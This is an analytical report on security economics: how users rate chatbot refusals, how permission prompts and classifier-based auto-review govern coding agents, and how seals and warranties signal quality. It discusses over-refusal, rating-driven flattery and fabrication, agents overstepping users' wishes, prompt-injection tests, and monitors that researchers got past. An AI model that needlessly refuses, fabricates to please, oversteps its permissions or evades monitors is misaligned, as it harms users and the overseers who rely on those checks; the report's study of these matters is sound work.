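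Expert buyers can also weaken the theory. According to Debate Security, the most security-conscious government agencies inspect a product's design, test it thoroughly and end up with fewer, more effective products. One telecommunications company said it spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on each detailed set of tests. Whether this helps other buyers depends on how much of the market the experts make up. If experts refuse to buy the weak tool, a company that supplies it still earns 80 from each of its other customers, compared with 20 from every customer if it supplies the strong one. Supplying the strong tool therefore earns more only if experts account for more than 75% of sales. If 1% of organisations test fully, their share of sales is far below that, even allowing for their size. Vendors also often sell different versions to government and to companies, so an agency's approval may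 not apply to the version others buy.

Experts can do more by publishing their results than by just choosing well. Secustick, for example, seems to have been withdrawn from sale after Tweakers.net exposed it.

The theory is weakest where harm is frequent and the buyer pays for it. Anderson describes a survey of fraud at cash machines. American banks had to prove a customer wrong when the customer disputed a withdrawal, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, which Anderson says is because they had a reason to spend the money well. Grigg similarly compares Visa with Barings, a British bank. Visa has millions of breaches a year, so it can measure what works, and it loses only a small percentage to them. Barings collapsed after a single breach, and nothing in its record before then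 had shown that its controls were weak.

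## How users rate chatbots that refuse

The seller of a login check seldom learns what users think of each interruption, but a company that runs an AI chatbot can ask users to rate every answer, including refusals. A chatbot may refuse because the answer could cause harm, as when someone asks how to get into a neighbour's email, or because it has no reliable answer, as when someone asks for today's gold price and it can't look prices up. Both refusals are friction for the user, but the first mainly protects the neighbour, while the second protects the user from believing a wrong number.

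### Votes in Chatbot Arena

On the public website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, reads answers from two AI models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that labelled the rest with 88% accuracy. The labels separate ethical refusals, which cite harm, the law or propriety, from technical refusals, which cite the model's own limitations.

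| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. Both models received the same request, so differences between requests can't explain these results, although differences between models might. After adjusting for the models and for the length and relevance of the answers, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

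Users seem to have disliked more about ethical refusals than the missing answer, since technical refusals don't give an answer either. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement of the user's motives, but the votes don't record users' reasons. Such refusals remain common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 answers and found that most of the models it tested gave ethical reasons for refusing, which put the blame on the user.

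Voters were much more tolerant of ethical language when the model also tried to help. Overall, answers with an ethical warning won about as often as ordinary answers, but they won only 27% of the time when matched directly against an ordinary answer. Longer ethical refusals also did better than short ones. Better explanations may be the reason, but longer answers of all kinds tended to win more votes.

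### Full, partial and flat refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to rate eight scripted exchanges each. Every exchange came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, someone asking how to make fire without matches was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime. The chatbot gave either a full answer or one of four other responses. The table shows the average ratings estimated by the researchers' statistical model, on scales from 1 to 7.

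| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with an offer of related help | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The partial answer discussed the topic in general terms and left out anything the user could act on. It lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants also rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason, even though it concealed that the chatbot was withholding anything. This may be because the chatbot didn't openly refuse. A partial answer also makes some of the friction harder to notice, because a camper who needs the missing detail may not realise that it is missing.

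The type of response explained 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, and the user's motive explained 0.04%. The figure for motive can understate how much people care whether a refusal prevents harm, because a harmful motive can make a refusal seem more appropriate and a full answer less so, and the two effects cancel out in an average. Whether the response suited the motive explained another 1.3%.

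Adding up the published coefficients for each combination of response and motive puts a flat refusal about 3.0 points below a full answer on appropriateness when the motive was harmless, and about 1.7 points below when it was harmful. Zheng and colleagues conclude, however, that participants with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals. They rely on individual coefficients, which can't be interpreted separately here because the response and the motive together determine whether the two match. Participants apparently gave refusals some credit for preventing harm, but still rated full answers as more appropriate on average.

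They had good reason to, because the questions were innocuous and the researchers had checked that no answer contained harmful content. Any camping guide explains how to light a fire without matches, so refusing to explain it would protect hardly anyone. The participants were also only imagining their motives, so the study can't show how people would rate a refusal to give dangerous help.

### A false answer or no answer

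*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether people rate friction above protection. It examines refusals that a chatbot gives because it lacks a reliable answer. In the study, 599 people in the United States each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Half of the chatbot's answers were correct and half were fabricated, except that some groups also received two or four refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response and the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5.

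Users were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with fabricated ones, and least satisfied with refusals. The drop in satisfaction from a fabricated answer to a refusal was roughly twice the drop from a correct answer to a fabricated one. Yet on average, users noticed that the fabricated answers were worse, rating them 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones.

The reported averages imply that participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 and of fabricated ones at about 3.1. They noticed a difference on average without necessarily knowing which answers were false, and a typical fabrication seemed fairly plausible. Someone who thinks an answer may well be right can reasonably prefer it to no answer. The participants also hadn't chosen the questions and didn't have to act on the answers. A person deciding whether to take two medicines together might be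 more grateful for a refusal.

Explanations helped only when refusals were rare. In some refusals, the chatbot explained that it had found too little or conflicting information. Among people who saw two refusals, these explanations raised average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Among people who saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to rule out chance. People who saw two explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied across all 18 responses than people who saw none (3.21 compared with 3.38).

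Refusing did not make the chatbot's other answers more credible. Participants rated them as no more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused, even though admitting ignorance could have made the chatbot seem more careful when it did answer. By contrast, extra steps made a contact-sharing app feel safer to some of its users.

At the end, however, participants rated the chatbot as a whole on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and the averages did not differ reliably between the groups. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty gave higher ratings to the chatbot that never refused. A company that asks for a rating after each answer could therefore conclude that refusals are hurting its product, while one that asks about the product overall might see no problem. The typical session lasted less than 17 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether months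 of refusals would change the overall rating.

### What users do after a refusal

Chat logs show what users do after a refusal, rather than what they say about it in ratings. But simply comparing conversations with and without refusals can mislead, because people who make risky requests may be more likely to leave whatever the chatbot replies. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addressed this by using the randomness in how chatbots generate text, which means that the same model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. In one pair of conversations, the AI model Vicuna received an identical request for a speech in the style of gangsters addressing their younger brothers. The user left after Vicuna refused in one conversation and continued after it complied in the other.

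Kireyev measured whether users sent another message after the chatbot's first reply. One analysis matched conversations with nearly identical requests, and another used all the risky conversations and adjusted statistically for what users had asked and how risky it was. The logs covered 15 models in 19 combinations of model and type of traffic, and 13 of these combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

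The adjustment made a large difference in some cases. For a model called Koala, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points less likely once Kireyev had accounted for their requests, and that smaller gap could have been due to chance. The largest effect, 17 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For GPT-4o, the effect was about 8 points in general traffic and 3 in a sample with more risky requests, so the effect of refusing depends on the users as well as the model.

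Sending another message is an imperfect sign of satisfaction, because a satisfied user may leave once she has her answer and an annoyed one may stay to argue. In risky conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. The estimated effect of refusal in these conversations was an 8-point rise in continuation, though the margin of error was wide enough to include a fall.

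The method also can't rule out a hidden difference between the requests that a model refused and those it answered. In six of the 13 cases, such a difference would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, but a smaller one could overturn the other seven. The logs come from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and from websites that attract enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products and suggests that companies measure the effect in their own logs.

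Some users may take a refused request to another chatbot. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how refusals affect the choice of model. Commercial models gave better answers but refused more, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. This gives companies a commercial reason to refuse less. A refusal also protects nobody if the user gets the same help elsewhere. According to the paper, a uniform policy for all models could remove this advantage for open-source models, but it could also concentrate the market in commercial ones.

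### Mistaken refusals

Many refusals deserve a low rating. Over-refusal means refusing requests that are harmless or that the model could have answered correctly, which creates friction for the user and protects nobody. Pasch used OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate speech and instructions for crime, to check requests that had been refused on ethical grounds. The tool did not flag 70% of them, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

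| Request that the model refused on ethical grounds | Refusal won | Refusal lost |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 7% | 55% |
| Flagged for any reason | 11% | 43% |
| Flagged as illicit | 15% | 34% |

Users voted against refusals less often when the request had been flagged, so they do make some allowance for why a model refuses. But over-refusal can explain only part of the penalty, because even refusals of flagged requests lost about four times as often as they won. The flags are only a rough guide to harm, since the flagging tool can miss dangerous requests and flag innocent ones.

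The voters were the people who had made the requests, so anyone else a refusal protected had no vote. A low rating from a would-be criminal may even be a sign that the safeguard worked.

A chatbot can also be wrong to refuse for lack of a reliable answer. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fabricated least often when it answered, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions that had answers, so its users would have good reason to complain. In Nahar and colleagues' own experiment, every question that the chatbot refused had a known answer, which other participants saw. Participants who rated those refusals low may have recognised that the chatbot should have been able to answer.

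A developer could separate these cases by asking independent reviewers whether each refusal was justified, then comparing their verdicts with users' ratings. If users marked down only the unjustified refusals, their ratings would be a good guide to which refusals to remove. Votes in Chatbot Arena suggest that users mark down both kinds, and unjustified refusals somewhat more.

### How ratings reach training and product decisions

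Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people prefer a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance, this process can teach a chatbot to guess. Nahar and colleagues warn of this risk, and their figures show how strong the incentive could be.

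In the group that saw no refusals, average satisfaction was about 3.0 for a fabricated answer and 0.75 points higher for a correct one. If a chatbot has a probability p of being right, then

expected rating for answering = 3.0 + 0.75p

Users rated unexplained refusals about 1.2 and explained ones 1.9 at best. Answering therefore gets a higher rating than refusing, even when the chatbot is certain to be wrong. Suppose a false answer harms a user three times as much as a correct one helps her. She would be better off with a refusal whenever the answer has less than a 75% chance of being correct, but a chatbot trained only on her satisfaction would never learn to refuse.

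Developers also often have AI models judge answers in place of people, and these judges are more lenient towards refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the Chatbot Arena comparisons to two such judges. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama 3 70B, compared with 8% among users. Pasch does not claim that either the users or the AI judges are right. A judge that favours cautious language could rate needless refusals as highly as useful ones.

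Reward models can rank refusals differently than users do. Zheng and colleagues tested five of them, along with GPT-4o as a judge. The models often ranked partial answers lowest among the ways of refusing, though participants liked them best after full answers. When the user had a harmful motive, several models ranked flat refusals first. Training on such scores may preserve refusals that users dislike, whether or not those refusals protect anyone.

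User ratings have visibly affected products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company later said that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together they had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The case concerned flattery rather than refusals, but it shows that training on users' approval can undermine a quality that users don't reward.

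In March 2026, OpenAI announced a new ChatGPT model in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). It wrote that users had complained about the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, refusing questions it could have answered safely or sounding preachy. The new model refused less. OpenAI's example was a request for help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. The old model began with a long explanation of what it could not help with, while the new one asked for the arrow's weight and speed and started on the physics. This looks like a sensible response to feedback, since the old model's caution about archery protected very few people.

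But the new model scored worse than its predecessor on tests of avoiding prohibited sexual content and handling conversations about self-harm, according to OpenAI's safety report, also titled *GPT-5.3 Instant*. The Decoder, in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search*, noted that it still did better on average than the older GPT-5.1 Instant at catching prohibited content. When OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm and said it would investigate why the results differed. The lower scores may be unrelated to the reduction in refusals, but either way users would notice the more direct answers and not the scores.

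## How users treat permission prompts in AI agents

AI agents take actions themselves, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run software on the user's computer. If a programmer tells one to delete old files, it may delete some that she still needs. A permission prompt lets her refuse the deletion before it happens.

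Permission prompts are often hard to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the command that would run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do.

A user who doesn't want to answer every prompt has several alternatives.

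| Choice | Friction for the user | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A click for most file edits, commands and uses of the network | She approves a dangerous action without noticing |
| Write allow rules for actions that never need approval | Writing and updating the rules | A broad rule permits almost anything |
| Confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment | Setting it up, and tasks that fail because they need something outside it | The agent can still damage what is inside |
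| Skip the checks | None | Nothing stops a dangerous action |
| Let a classifier decide | Occasional mistaken blocks | The classifier misses some dangerous actions |

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, and the classifier reviews nearly everything else. The classifier sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

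Codex has a similar feature. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how the agent works inside a sandbox and a reviewer model judges its requests to go outside it.

### How often users approve

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

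These two figures are weaker evidence than they look. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99.9% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received inside OpenAI. Fatigue can't explain that rate, because a program doesn't get tired. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

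How users avoid prompts is better evidence that they find them tiresome. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a general-purpose program such as Python, which can do almost anything. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had ever skipped the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some of these users may have put the agent in a sandbox first, which would make skipping the prompts reasonable. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of users whose rules allowed every command beginning with "python".

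More experienced users give the agent more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may still care about oversight but have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

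Programmers give mixed accounts of how carefully they read permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, who could choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% checked more closely when the agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

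*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of damage by AI agents, of which 105 involved a problem with user review. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission, and in 31 the prompt had not told the user enough. These counts can't show whether skipping prompts is riskier than relying on uninformative ones, because nobody knows how many users did each without trouble.

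### One dangerous prompt among many

Anthropic paid for a study of whether people notice dangerous commands. The 1,053 professional testers used the coding agent in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the prompt. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

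The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier for each command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Keeping the prompts would have stopped about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone, and the testers would still have had to answer every prompt.

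Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The drop resembles habituation to browser warnings. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

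The study probably underestimates how careful programmers are with their own work. The testers weren't risking their own files, and it is harder to tell that a dangerous-looking command is out of place in an unfamiliar project. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual. Anthropic, which sells the product that did better, also decided what counted as dangerous.

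People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

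| How participants gave permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Necessary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Answered prompts that an AI reviewer passed on | 10 | 54% | 3% |
| Set their own rules in advance | 11 | 40% | Few |

Prompts can therefore provide some protection. The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, there were only 18, and more than a third concerned something the participant had not requested. But a programmer sees far more prompts, usually as raw commands, and hardly any are dangerous.

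The AI reviewer passed all seven unrequested actions on to the participants, who approved 46% of them, so every failure in that group was a person's decision. The group that set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan found that this group blocked reliably less than the group that was asked to approve every action.

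All three groups nevertheless felt about equally in control. They also rated effort similarly, although one group had answered 18 prompts and the others 10 or 11. So their ratings did not vary with protection or friction, perhaps because the session took about 11 minutes and each participant tried only one system.

More attention would not solve every problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

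### The missing false-alarm rate

The classifier's catch rate of 89% means little without a false-alarm rate, since some antivirus apps caught a lot of malware only by blocking almost everything. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate in its August announcement. In March, it had published one for the original version, along with results from using only the first of the classifier's two stages. The first stage is a quick check that tends to block when in doubt, and the second looks more closely at whatever the first flags.

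| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The harmless actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The 52 dangerous ones were real cases in which the agent went beyond what an employee wanted. Because this sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

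Anthropic uses both stages, accepting a higher miss rate to cut the number of harmless actions blocked from 850 in 10,000 to 40. Users who met that many mistaken blocks might have turned the classifier off, though a maker that cared only about how its product felt to use might have made the same choice. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

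If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier that catches 83% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones will be right in only about 17% of its blocks. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But if every session had 26 actions, all harmless, the March false-alarm rate of 0.4% would also produce a block in about 10% of sessions. Users may hardly notice the blocks, because the agent usually tries something else without asking them.

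The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" on a system where some of those jobs belonged to colleagues. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions and 111 safe ones. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions and blocked 20% of the safe ones, partly because the agent often changed project files directly, which auto mode allows without a check. Of the actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

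Ji and colleagues say their miss rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests where the limits of the user's permission were hard to work out. Their test also predates the August version. But it does show that a catch rate of 89% on clearly dangerous commands is weak evidence about the catch rate on unclear ones. Anthropic's testers refused few of the clearly dangerous commands, and no one has tested programmers on Ji and colleagues' requests.

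Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automatic review stopped 90.3% of simulated cases in which the agent overstepped, and that sessions paused for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewer rejected 0.9% of real requests, but this is not quite a false-alarm rate because some of those requests may have been dangerous. The two percentages also come from different sets of actions, one simulated and one real.

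### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. An AI model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, limited to users who had agreed to share their data. The model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning something like deleting rows from a working company database, and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm (7 or above) that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

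This comparison is closer to what buyers want to know than a catch rate, because it measures harm that happened. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If users ran equal numbers of sessions in each mode, and 63 in each did serious harm, the two modes would be equally safe. Yet if the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

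Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Gusto says he leaves auto mode and checks each step himself when working on systems that customers depend on. Mistakes in those systems are more serious whoever approves them, which could make manual approval look less safe than it is. Auto mode could also look less safe than it is, because its sessions tend to run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm. Assigning the mode at random would remove both biases.

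### Outside tests

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for dangerous actions that auto mode would miss. Apollo shared some of the cases it had missed, and Anthropic improved auto mode's classifier. Apollo then retested the classifier on cases Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the cases, shared and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

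The unseen cases matter most because Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to fit them. The rates come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives none, but warns that a monitor that intervenes too early will block too much. Without false-alarm rates from before and after the improvement, outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from better judgement and how much from blocking more. Apollo also sells its own product for monitoring agents.

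Anthropic also commissioned a second company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in text the agent reads are meant to misdirect it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. If runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate near 4%, rather than the 0.4% that 720 independent attempts would give.

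The result is also weak evidence about the classifier. The same attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The figures for OpenAI's product are more informative. With full access, 19% of attempts against its model succeeded, compared with 5.8% when automatic review was on. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards.

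The UK's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every version it tested of a monitor that Anthropic uses internally to review agents' actions. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes how another researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of trials run after it became the default. The developer Simon Willison found the argument about tired users convincing, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed and asked for more independent confirmation.

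The evidence for replacing prompts is fairly strong for users who click through them. Prompts were the most visible safeguard in Claude Code, and in the tester study they stopped about one dangerous command in seven. If a quarter of sessions skip prompts, they stop closer to one in ten overall. A classifier that rarely interrupts could miss several times as many dangerous commands as Anthropic reports and still protect these users better. The case for replacing prompts is much weaker for users who read and understand each command before approving it.

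### Why users switched

Auto mode became available to some customers on 24 March 2026 and to all Claude Code users on 10 July. Anthropic published the tester study on 7 August and made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. By version 2.1.283 it was the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Companies that adopted auto mode in the spring could not have been responding to a study published in August. Those Vorwerck interviewed for Anthropic mostly talked about effort. "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time," said an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. But his company's security and legal staff had considered skipping the checks too dangerous, so he had begun building a similar classifier himself. An engineer at Gusto likewise wanted the speed of working without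 checks, but with less risk. Anthropic chose these customers for an advertisement, so their interviews can illustrate users' reasons but not how common each one is.

After auto mode became the default, many users started using it without choosing it. Those who had already set another mode kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's employees chose automatic review. Trębacz and colleagues report that most of the text these employees processed with the Codex desktop app went through automatic review, but OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows that the company's own settings turn the reviewer on.

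Price complicates the question further. The classifier uses extra computing power, and Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for it on the day it published the safety data. A customer on OpenAI's forum saw on a dashboard that automatic review accounted for a surprisingly large share of their company's usage, and asked in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high* what it did and whether it could be disabled.

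Anthropic has not published the share of sessions in auto mode before and after each of these changes. Even those figures would not show how much each change affected use, because the safety results, the lower price and the news of the coming default all came out on the same day. A large employer could test the effects of the safety results and the default separately by showing the results to some randomly chosen teams, changing the default for others, and counting how many programmers in each group still used auto mode a month later.

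## How tests, seals, warranties and insurance stand in for users' own observation

A bookkeeper who can't tell whether her login code works may trust somebody who claims to know. Websites display seals, auditors sign reports, laboratories publish scores, sellers offer warranties and insurers set prices. Economists call these signals, meaning things a buyer can observe that indicate a quality she can't. In 1973, Michael Spence used education to explain when a signal is informative. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree can indicate ability if studying is harder for less able people, so that fewer of them find it worthwhile. Similarly, a signal about a security tool can be informative if it costs the seller of a weak tool more than the seller of a strong one.

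### What a signal has to cost

The company in the earlier example earns 20 a year per user from a strong login check, or 80 if it secretly supplies a weak one. The yearly chance of a break-in is 0.2% with the strong check and 1% with the weak one. Suppose sellers of strong tools promise to pay 7,500 to anyone who suffers a break-in.

| Yearly profit per user | No warranty | Warranty of 7,500 |
|---|---|---|
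| Strong tool, sold for 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Weak tool, passed off as strong for 100 | 80 | 5 |
| Weak tool, sold honestly for 40 without a warranty | 20 | 20 |

Without the warranty, the seller of a weak tool earns the most by lying. With it, expected payments reduce the liar's profit by 75 and the profit of an honest seller with a strong tool by only 15, so the liar would earn more by admitting that the tool is weak. In this example, the payment has to be between 6,000 and 10,000. Below 6,000, lying is still more profitable, and above 10,000, even the seller of a strong tool loses money.

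Exclusions can make a warranty uninformative. If the small print excludes nine break-ins in ten, a promise of 7,500 costs a dishonest seller 7.5 a year instead of 75, which makes lying profitable again. Buyers may also become careless once they have a warranty, or argue with the seller about whose fault a break-in was.

A flat fee has no such effect. If a seal costs every seller 10 a year per user, the honest seller keeps 10 and the liar keeps 70. A seal can therefore be informative only if the organisation awarding it rejects weak products more often than strong ones.

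### Trust seals

By Bayes' theorem, a seal should raise a visitor's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether two well-known seals met that condition.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited and tested websites, to find out which sites deserved trust. It gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe, the best-known seal, and BBBOnLine, a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau.

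| | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Sites without it | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One site with the seal offered free gifts, and giving it an email address led to 485 emails a week.

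Edelman attributes the difference to adverse selection, in which the sellers with the most to hide are the keenest to take part. The seal itself didn't make these sites worse. A well-known site gains little from a seal, but an unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses may gain a lot. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, so a bad site could get the seal about as cheaply as a good one. TRUSTe also earned a fee for every site it approved and nothing for those it refused. It had reportedly withdrawn two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

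Complex sites can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple ones, and they might also be more likely to seek a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant. He could not remove the mismatch between SiteAdvisor's tests, which measured spam and spyware, and TRUSTe's rules, which mostly concerned privacy policies. A site could follow the rules and still bombard people with email, though visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

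TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings. If the least trustworthy sites are the most likely to apply, a certifier can improve every site it certifies, reject the worst 12% and still have members that are less trustworthy than average. In 2014 TRUSTe settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

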